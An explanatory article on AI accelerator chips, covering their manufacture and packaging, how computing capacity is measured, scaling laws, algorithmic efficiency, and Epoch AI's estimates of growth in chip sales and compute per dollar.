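# AI chips and the semiconductor industry: how hardware supply shapes the pace of AI progress

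## What is an AI chip, and how is one made?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built mainly for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. The best-known ones come from the American company Nvidia, which calls them GPUs (graphics processing units) because they descend from chips that drew video-game images. Google designs its own, the TPU (tensor processing unit), and Amazon has the Trainium series. AI companies run thousands of these chips in data centres. Training produces a model, the large set of numbers at the core of a chatbot or an image generator. Inference is running the finished model. "Compute" means the computing power used for either, and also the total number of operations a job takes.

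Most companies that sell AI chips under their own names do not manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly every leading AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Epoch AI is a research organisation that measures trends in AI and produces much of the public data on chip production.

### What an accelerator does

A model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, called weights, arranged in rectangular tables called matrices. To produce an answer, the computer turns the user's input into numbers and multiplies them by one matrix after another. Multiplying two matrices that each have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns produces a million entries. Each entry takes 1,000 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of about two billion floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A chip's speed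 is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak rating of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At that speed, the two billion operations take about a millionth of a second.

Each of the million entries can be computed independently, so a chip can work on many at once. An ordinary processor has a few fast, flexible cores, which suit long sequences of steps where each depends on the one before. The H100 has 16,896 small arithmetic units, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 GPU detailed*, plus circuits that only multiply matrices.

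The arithmetic units need a steady supply of numbers from memory. When a chip multiplies two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, it uses each number it fetches in 1,000 multiplications. When a chatbot writes its reply one word at a time, the work is closer to multiplying a matrix by a single column, which uses each weight in only one multiplication. The arithmetic units then sit idle until more weights arrive. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) describes a shift towards this matrix-by-column work in generative models and a greater need for memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units.

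Training a large model takes many chips. According to Liu and Wong, in *How We'll Reach a 1 Trillion Transistor GPU*, training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, required 5 billion billion operations per second for a whole day and 3 trillion bytes of memory. A single H100 running at its peak rate would need about seven years to do that much computation, and the data would fill the memory of 38 H100s. Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, write that OpenAI used an estimated 10,000 of Nvidia's older V100 chips for GPT-3 and reportedly 25,000 A100s for GPT-4. They also mention a planned OpenAI machine with 400,000 of the newer GB200s.

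The work splits well because engineers can give each chip different training examples or a different block of the same matrix. If they halve a matrix multiplication along the rows of the first matrix, the columns of the second and the dimension the two share, eight chips can each do an eighth of the arithmetic, while the total data that has to move doubles. That tradeoff is worthwhile, but the traffic keeps growing as the pieces get smaller, so a large cluster needs a very fast network to keep its chips busy.

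### From design to data centre

Nvidia's H100 is a good chip to follow through production because analysts have described its parts in detail. Nvidia's engineers start from a list of requirements, write an abstract model of the circuit's logic, and use software to turn the model into a physical layout. Wccftech's *Demystifying the AI Chip Supply Chain* lists Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens as the software firms. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, according to Grunewald and Phenicie. Google designs the architecture of its TPU but pays Broadcom, another American chip company, to do the physical design and place the orders with TSMC, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025).

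A chip's layout must be designed for one node, or generation of manufacturing process. Node names such as "5 nm" and "3 nm" once referred to a measured length on the chip but are now just labels. The H100 has about 80 billion transistors and is made with TSMC's 4N process, a relative of the 5 nm node.

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips other firms have designed. It starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across, and a set of photomasks, which act as stencils for the circuit. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, project a mask's pattern onto it, wash away part of the coating and etch the material under the gaps. They repeat this layer by layer, over hundreds of steps, to build first the transistors and then the metal wiring above them. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines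 that print with it. According to *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), TSMC makes the H100's processor at its Fab 18 in Tainan. People in the industry call processors from the newest nodes leading-edge logic, to distinguish them from memory chips.

A finished wafer carries a grid of identical rectangles, and each rectangle, once a saw has cut it out, is a die. The H100's die covers 814 mm². If the outermost 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, as Epoch AI assumes, the rest is a circle 294 mm across with an area of about 67,900 mm². Dividing by 814 gives 83. But rectangles do not fill a circle, and those that hang over the edge are waste. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies is

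N ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the usable diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term is the 83, the second takes off about 23 for the edge, and so roughly 60 dies fit. Careful placement gains a few more.

Some of the 60 dies will be faulty. Yield is the share that work, and it falls as dies get bigger because a larger area is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives 50 to 85% as typical for advanced nodes, which means 30 to 51 good dies per wafer, or 42 at a 70% yield. Nvidia gets more usable dies by building in spare processing blocks. The full design has 144, according to TweakTown, but the H100 is sold with 132 switched on, so a die with a defect in one or two blocks can still become an H100.

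The memory in an AI chip like the H100 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies with vertical wires running through the silicon. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. In the H100's generation, a stack has eight memory dies on top of a controller and exchanges data with the processor over 1,024 lines, compared with 64 for a module of ordinary DDR5 computer memory, as Patel and colleagues explain. The standard H100 has five working stacks of 16 gigabytes each, for a total of 80 gigabytes, and the sixth position can hold a blank piece of silicon that only provides structural support.

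TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging. In its version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the processor die and the HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. The interposer is needed because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Advanced packaging also gets around a limit on die size. Lithography machines cannot print a die larger than 26 by 33 mm (858 mm²), and the H100 is already close to that, so Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, combines more than one processor die in a package.

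A failed packaging attempt ruins both the good die and the memory packaged with it. Epoch AI estimates that 95 to 99% of attempts succeed for the H100's type of package. At that rate, the 42 good dies from the example wafer become 40 or 41 finished chips, so a million H100s would take about 25,000 wafers.

Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn mount the packages on boards and build the servers, commonly with eight H100s in each. The largest buyers are hyperscalers, the biggest cloud and data-centre operators, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Their spending on chips, buildings and other long-lived assets is called capital expenditure, or capex. Buyers compare chips on price-performance, the computing power a dollar buys. A key figure for sellers is gross margin, the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of making the product.

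An AI chip takes months to go from wafer to shipment. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. The HBM must be available when packaging starts, so it is also made at least 8 weeks before shipment. A chip that ships at the end of December was typically a wafer in early September and entered packaging in early November. The 16-week figure depends on the starting point. In its dataset on chip components, Epoch AI counts from the completed wafer and uses 10 weeks, with a range of 8 to 14. The wait can also be much longer. In 2023, Nvidia ordered H100 wafers well before it needed them and left them at TSMC, almost finished, until packaging capacity was available.

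The chip still has to be installed after Nvidia sells it. Epoch AI assumes this takes between one and a half and six months, so the December chip would start running between mid-February and the end of June.

### Counting in H100-equivalents

Counting chips of different generations is a poor way to measure computing power, because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, converts them all into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rating, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, counts as 0.66 H100e. The ratings are "dense", meaning that they exclude any speedup from skipping multiplications by zero. Epoch AI chose 8-bit numbers because it understands that AI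 companies now use them widely for inference and, at the major laboratories, for training.

The H100e measure does not account for memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM where the H100 has 80, which makes it better for serving a large chatbot, but its arithmetic rating is the same, so it counts as 1.00 H100e. Chips with equal ratings can also differ in how fast they pass data to neighbouring chips, which matters when a model is too big for one chip.

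Real workloads run below a chip's peak rate because the arithmetic units are idle for part of the time, while data arrive from memory or from other chips. If a training run reached 40% of the peak rate (a figure chosen only for illustration), training GPT-3 on a single H100 would take seventeen years instead of seven. The share of peak that a workload reaches varies by chip, by model, and between training and inference, so no fixed discount will correct for it.

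Despite these omissions, H100e is probably fine for tracking how much arithmetic the world's chips could do, but considerably worse for estimating how many AI agents they could run. Epoch AI has since built an Inference Performance Index, which includes memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that on this index, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

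### Counting in gigawatts

AI companies often state their capacity in electrical power rather than number of chips. OpenAI, for example, gave its capacity at the end of 2025 as 1.9 gigawatts (a gigawatt is a billion watts) and did not publish a chip count. A chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, and a data centre's power supply limits how many it can run. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a capacity of tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI compares to the peak electricity demand of New York state.

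Converting a data centre's gigawatts into computing power requires allowing for the electricity used by servers, networking and cooling, because the chips' own rated power is only about half of what the data centre draws. "IT power" covers the computing equipment but not the cooling and other building loads. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for three chips; the last column is the second column divided by the third.

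| Chip | H100e per chip | IT power per installed chip | H100e per gigawatt of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 1,453 W | 0.69 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | 871 W | 0.75 million |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) | 2.53 | 2,090 W | 1.21 million |

A gigawatt of GB200s does about 1.8 times as much arithmetic as a gigawatt of H100s, so a power figure is a poor measure of computing capacity unless the age of the chips is known. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's capacity at 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, by assuming that the company's purchases of capacity followed Nvidia's sales mix from year to year. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing was 1.64 million. The two estimates are close, but the range is wide, partly because it is unclear whether OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling. Epoch AI thinks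 it 90% likely that it does not.

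## How much of AI progress depends on more computing power?

Chips matter to AI progress because models generally get better when developers train them with more compute. Developers can also get a better model from the same compute by improving their algorithms or data. How much chip supply matters therefore depends on how much progress has come from more compute and how much from these improvements, and on whether finding and using better algorithms also requires chips.

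### What ten times more compute buys

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and then take minus the natural logarithm of that probability; the loss is the average. Researchers have found that loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows, a pattern they call a scaling law:

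L = E + k/C^α

Here L is the loss, C is training compute and k is a constant. E is the irreducible loss, which more compute can't remove because text isn't perfectly predictable. The exponent α sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models and measured α at 0.093 and E at 1.9. They also cite a 2022 result of 0.154, which was based on different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens.

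Ten times as much compute multiplies the reducible part of the loss by 10^(−α), a cut of 19% with the lower exponent and 30% with the higher. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.9, which is 1.0 above the floor. With the lower exponent, tenfold compute reduces the loss to about 2.7 and raises the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token from 5.5% to 6.7%. Halving the reducible loss would take about 1,700 times as much compute with the lower exponent, or 90 times with the higher. Each further cut of the same proportion requires multiplying compute by the same factor again, which is why AI companies want many times more chips.

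A small fall in loss can still make a large difference to what a model can do. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the training compute of 809 language models with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. After adjusting for release date and developer, it finds that ten times as much training compute raises the log-odds of the score by 0.79, which would take a model from 50% to about 69%. Another tenfold increase would take it to about 83%.

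Compute mattered most for the best models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top scorer at the end of the data, used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute as Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top scorer at the start. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. Across all 809 models, though, compute explains only about a third of the differences in scores. The compute a major developer needed to reach a fixed, low score also fell 50-fold, so matching older top models takes far fewer chips than advancing the frontier.

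### How fast training runs have grown

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020 (90% interval 4x to 6x), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Developers have done this by using more and better chips and training for longer. Longer training is the only one of these that needs no new hardware. It has contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*, which warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

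The top laboratories have also been able to grow faster than chip production because they do not yet use most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that once they have a much larger share, their growth will follow total chip output more closely.

The largest training run that Epoch AI has estimated is that of xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak 8-bit rate would need about 73 days to do that much arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* also covers two 2025 models from Anthropic. It gives 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4, which it labels speculative, and 3.4 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Sonnet estimate rests on Anthropic's comments about cost, so its range is wide, from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong,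 gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 Anthropic model that is "probably Mythos 5". This is one forum author's guess and deserves much less weight than the Grok 4 estimate.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less

OpenAI used to increase training compute around 100-fold with each whole-number generation of GPT. GPT-5 probably broke that pattern in August 2025, since it likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

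The explanation lies in how developers divide compute between pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers shape how it uses what it learned. They increasingly do this through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Most developers used to use about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods produced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training now needs to spend only $20 million and $2 million.

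OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for the necessary experiments, and was under competitive pressure to release something. Epoch AI also argues that the reduction in training compute is temporary. Post-training was easy to scale up because it used such a small part of the total compute. Once it uses about as much as pre-training, tripling it roughly doubles the total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

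OpenAI's use of computing power grew in the meantime. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on compute for research and development, including final training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Its total capacity grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100e during 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports a roughly even split that year between inference and research and development. Most of the 2024 research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Reasoning models also increase demand for inference because they generate much more text per answer.

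GPT-5 is some evidence against the finding by Mertens and colleagues that compute explains nearly all frontier progress. Their data end in March 2025, with GPT-4.5 as the best model. Five months later, OpenAI released GPT-5, which beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks and probably took less compute to train.

### How fast efficiency is improving

Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers can reach the same capability with less training compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, provides the most widely used estimate, a gain of about 3x a year, based on a statistical model fitted to hundreds of language models. Ho has since reviewed newer work in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and his best guess is now 10x a year. The estimates he lists include two from 2025. One, which he co-wrote, gives 6x, 10x or 20x depending on the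 method, and the other, by Scher, has a median of 16x.

Experiments give lower estimates. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Han trained small models with different combinations of published methods and public text collections from various years, then tested them on easy benchmarks.

| Source | Basis | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical fit to models from 2012–2023 | 3x (1.5x to 64x) |
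| Mertens and colleagues | Exam scores, 2022–2025 | About 3.5x, from 7.5x over the period |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extrapolated to larger scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1x |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.57x (1.49x to 1.65x) |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess, including post-training | 10x (2x to 50x) |

The ranges are wide partly because the data are poor. Developers often keep training compute secret, and few benchmarks stay useful long enough to show a trend. Some researchers pick a capability level and track the smallest compute that reaches it, but they may then have only a handful of models to fit a trend to. Ho mentions one such fit that implied a gain of 30,000x a year. His own 2024 model assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any time. That is clearly wrong, and a critique by Parker Whitfill suggests that the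 true rate could be as much as nine times slower. Mertens and colleagues found that even models from the same developer can differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they turn compute into exam scores.

Researchers also measure different things. In experiments by Dwarkesh Patel and Han, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model designs and training methods gave a 3.7-fold gain, so a study that holds the data fixed will miss much of the improvement. Their work leaves out reinforcement learning and synthetic data (text that other models wrote), and some improvements may only show up in larger models than the ones they used. Studies that use benchmarks can overestimate the gains if developers have trained their models to do well on those tests.

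Multiplying the growth rates of compute and efficiency gives the growth of "effective compute", which can then be roughly split between the two. If training compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 15x, and compute contributes 59% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Its share falls to 41% if efficiency grows 10x a year and rises to 78% if efficiency grows 1.57x. But this treats the two as independent, and some of the efficiency gains may depend on having more chips.

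### Does better software need more chips?

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tried to measure how much compute researchers need to test new ideas. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the FLOP used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it, where the paper gave enough detail, and recorded how powerful the hardware was.

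Many of the 36 innovations took very little computing power. A limit of eight H100s, the number in one standard server, would have ruled out only about half of them. So would a limit on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The experiments behind the Transformer, the 2017 design that today's chatbots use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight older Nvidia chips. A single H100 at its peak 8-bit rate could do that in under six hours. Nine of the innovations needed almost no arithmetic because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though some of those took a lot of hardware to test. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

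Barnett's method undercounts the compute that innovations needed because it includes only published experiments. It leaves out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, and anything that closed laboratories kept to themselves. The larger tests matter because many ideas work on small models and then disappoint on large ones, according to Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5. The method may also overstate how much compute was necessary, since researchers with fewer chips would have used them more carefully. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5x a year, and Barnett calculates that by 2028 the median innovation would use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s.

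An innovation that took few resources to find can need a lot of compute to make much difference. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. They extrapolated that the gain would be 352-fold at the compute used for notable models in 2023. A later change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text added a further 3.7-fold gain. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the other improvements they tested each gave less than a twofold gain at any scale.

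If this is right, much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress is the growing benefit of a few old ideas as developers buy more chips, and that progress would slow if growth in the chip supply did. This would also fit Barnett's result, since eight chips were enough to invent the Transformer but far too few to get its full benefit. The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights and a small error in the measured exponents would change the 2023 figure a lot. Ho and colleagues had looked for changes in the exponents in their own data and found the effect negligible. The argument may also apply less to better training data, which Ho thinks is behind much of the recent progress.

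Research labour might also make up for a shortage of chips, if better researchers can choose their experiments more carefully. This matters for forecasts in which AI systems do the research, because the amount of research labour could then grow much faster than the supply of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for evidence in the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted the equation

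ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, tells us how strongly companies shift from people to chips when chips get relatively cheaper. If it is above 1, extra labour can largely replace compute. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips eventually holds research back however much labour there is.

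The first version of the estimate gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which means that research labour and compute can easily replace each other. The second version measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model, since experiments get more expensive as models grow. It gave a σ of −0.10, statistically no different from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

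Neither result is strong evidence, because there were only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They assumed it was always one third of training compute, whereas Epoch AI thinks OpenAI spent more on experiments than on final runs in 2024. This assumption weakens the second version most, because it makes the number of large experiments the same for every company and year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, which seems fair.

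Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI progress could speed up without growth in compute or human staff only if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think this figure has been rising.

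## How fast is AI computing capacity growing, and how much of that comes from better chips?

The AI chips sold each quarter have added about 2.5 times as much computing power each year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, new capacity doubles every nine months. It can grow because buyers spend more on chips or because each dollar buys more compute:

compute sold in a year = spending on chips × compute per dollar

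Growth in spending and growth in compute per dollar also multiply. If spending doubles and compute per dollar rises by half, compute sold triples. Separating the two is useful because they have different limits. Companies can raise spending only as long as they can find the money, while compute per dollar depends on engineering and on how much sellers charge.

### Counting the world's AI chips

Most chip companies don't publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from financial accounts. Its *Methodology* explains the calculation for each company. Nvidia reports its revenue from data-centre computing every quarter. Epoch AI uses the company's comments to investors to split that revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by its estimated price. In the quarter ending January 2025, for example, Nvidia had $11 billion of revenue from its Blackwell chips.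 At about $37,000 each, that is nearly 300,000 chips, or about 750,000 H100 equivalents.

There is less evidence for other companies. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI estimates how much Google pays Broadcom, then divides by a modelled production cost per chip plus Broadcom's margin to get the number of chips. It relies mainly on an Amazon disclosure for Trainium2 and on outside analysts for the Chinese company Huawei. A typical 90% range for one type of chip in one quarter runs from about two thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. Epoch AI has the least confidence in the Amazon figures.

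Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's chip shipments roughly matches figures from the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. The model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the model's total was 10.7 million H100e, 7% below the 11.6 million that Huang's figures imply. That gap is small next to yearly growth of 2.5x or more.

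If Epoch AI missed the same share of chips every year, such as a tenth, its total would be too low but its growth rate would be right. An error that changes over time would distort the growth rate. The Blackwell undercount may be one, because it affects only the recent data and would make growth look slightly too slow.

These figures count all chips sold, including those not yet installed in a data centre, and don't subtract retired chips. Retirements make little difference while sales grow this fast. If sales grow 2.5x a year, chips sold in the last twelve months account for 60% of all the compute ever sold, and chips more than three years old for only about 6%.

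### Is it 3.3x a year or 2.5x?

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI compute sold had grown 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. At that rate, it doubles every seven months. Epoch AI added up the H100 equivalents (H100e) sold in each quarter, then found the constant growth rate that best matched the totals by fitting a straight line to their logarithms.

The 2.5x figure, from Epoch AI's October 2026 update, is lower mainly because it starts in 2024 and so leaves out the rapid growth of 2023. Growth that year was roughly 6x because Nvidia was increasing production of the H100 just as ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for chips. Nvidia and Google together added about 117,000 H100e in the first quarter of 2023 and about 693,000 in the first quarter of 2024.

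Over five years, growth of 3.3x a year compounds to a 390-fold increase, while 2.5x a year compounds to a 98-fold increase. The lower rate is the better guide to the present because conditions in 2023 were unusual. It is also close to the 2.3x a year that Epoch AI found in an older, longer series on the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips since 2019.

Signs that growth has slowed further since 2024 aren't statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled in computing capacity between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s. That is about half the capacity that all the companies in Epoch AI's data sold in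 the third quarter of 2025. The number of TPUs shipped rose by about 65%, and the average chip became about 1.2 times as powerful.

### How much came from money

To find how much compute a dollar buys, Epoch AI divided the performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by their total price:

compute per dollar = Σ (performance × units) / Σ (price × units)

The totals cover 24 chip models. Performance here means a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800 trillion, or about 610 billion per dollar at its 2025 price of $26,000. The average chip sold in late 2025 provided about 1.4 trillion per dollar.

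Compute per dollar grew 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years, based on a fit over the twelve quarters from early 2023 to late 2025. If compute sold grew 3.3x a year, spending must have grown about 2.2x a year (3.3 / 1.49). On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for two thirds of the growth in compute sold, and compute per dollar accounts for one third.

This conclusion is fairly robust. With the lowest plausible growth in compute (2.7x) and the highest in compute per dollar (66%), each contributes about half. At the opposite extreme, spending contributes nearly 80%. The periods don't match exactly, since the 3.3x estimate begins a year earlier, but adding up Epoch AI's quarterly data for 2023 to 2025 gives almost the same split. It also shows how much the split changed from year to year:

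| Year | Spending on AI chips, 2025 dollars | Growth in spending | Growth in compute per dollar | Growth in compute sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1x | 1.23x | 3.8x |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6x | 1.91x | 3.1x |

In 2024, buyers tripled their spending and mostly bought more of the same chip, the H100. Compute per dollar was nearly flat until the middle of that year, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Spending grew much more slowly in 2025, and gains in compute per dollar contributed more to the growth in computing capacity than increased spending did.

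The 2025 result depends partly on how Epoch AI scores the GB300, a later version of Blackwell. In the sales data, which use 8-bit operations, the GB300 and the older GB200 each count as 2.53 H100e. In the price-performance data, the GB300 scores about 1.5 times as high as the GB200, probably because it is especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic, which only that measure counts. If the two chips are scored equally, compute per dollar grew about 1.7x in 2025, roughly the same as spending, and the trend for the whole period falls from 49% a year to about 40%. The 40% figure is arguably the better one to compare with the 3.3x estimate, because both then use 8-bit operations, and it makes the contribution of spending slightly larger.

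Compute per dollar can also rise without better chips, if Nvidia cuts its prices or buyers switch to a cheaper supplier. Epoch AI assumes that the price of an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which alone would raise compute per dollar by 15%. It prices TPUs and Trainium chips at roughly what Google and Amazon pay to have them made, while the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's large profit. Amazon's Trainium2 and Google's TPU v6e accounted for 7% of spending in 2025 but 18% of the performance. Without them, compute per dollar would have risen 81% that year instead of 91%, so most of the improvement came from other sources, mainly the move to Blackwell.

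An error in the estimated prices of Nvidia's chips would affect this side of the split too. Suppose Blackwells sold for 15% less than Epoch AI estimates. Nvidia's revenue is known, so spending would stay the same, but the company would have sold more chips for that money. Compute sold and compute per dollar would both be higher. This is one of several possible explanations for the gap between Epoch AI's count and Huang's.

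### Why older studies found slower improvement

The best-known earlier estimate is from 2022, when Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. It doubled faster for the GPUs that machine-learning researchers used, and more slowly for the GPUs with the best performance per dollar in each month.

| Chips | Period | Doubling time (interval) | Growth per year |
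|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3) | 49% |
| 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 2006–2021 | 2.07 years (1.54 to 3.13) | 40% |
| All 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 2.46 years (2.24 to 2.72) | 33% |
| Best GPU of each month | 2006–2021 | 2.95 years (2.54 to 3.52) | 26% |

The top row has a 90% interval and the others have 95% intervals. The intervals for AI chips sold and for machine-learning GPUs overlap a lot, so those two may not really differ. The gap with the full set of 470 needs more explanation.

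Number format probably explains a large part of it. The 2022 study measured arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, which were once standard. AI developers have since moved to 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, and chip designers have added circuits that quickly multiply matrices of them. An older Epoch AI analysis, republished by ALLPCB, estimated that these circuits do 16-bit arithmetic about ten times as fast as a chip's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A 32-bit trend misses that gain. Work by Bergal in 2019, which the 2022 study reviews, found that performance per dollar doubled every 4.4 years at 32 bits but every 1.8 years for 16-bit operations that combine a multiplication and an addition. The 1.8-year figure is weak because Epoch AI suspects it rests on only nine data points. Epoch AI's own comparison, using 91 GPUs with 16-bit ratings, found no significant difference between the two formats.

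Estimates also differ because a chip may have several prices. Nvidia's A100 launched in 2020 as part of a server with a list price of $199,000, or about $25,000 per chip. By 2023, buyers could get the chip alone for around $10,000. Using the lower price gives the A100 two and a half times as much compute per dollar. The newer Epoch AI estimate is meant to reflect what buyers actually paid, but for every chip except the H100 it uses a single price for the chip's whole time on sale, so it misses later discounts.

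The 2022 study also gave every GPU model equal weight, however many units it sold. The newer estimate weights chips by spending, so it changes when buyers change what they buy. In late 2025 the average was well below the best chips. A TPU v6e gave about 3.6 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, two and a half times the average, although Google's low procurement cost raises that figure. When a much better chip arrives, the average barely moves at first and then jumps as sales shift, as happened with Blackwell. A three-year trend that includes one such jump could easily overstate or understate long-run growth. The 2022 study raised a similar concern about its machine-learning GPUs. Laboratories had been spending more to get top chips, so the faster trend might reflect their buying habits more than progress in hardware.

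Inflation makes only a small difference over three years. Without adjusting for it, the 49% becomes 45%.

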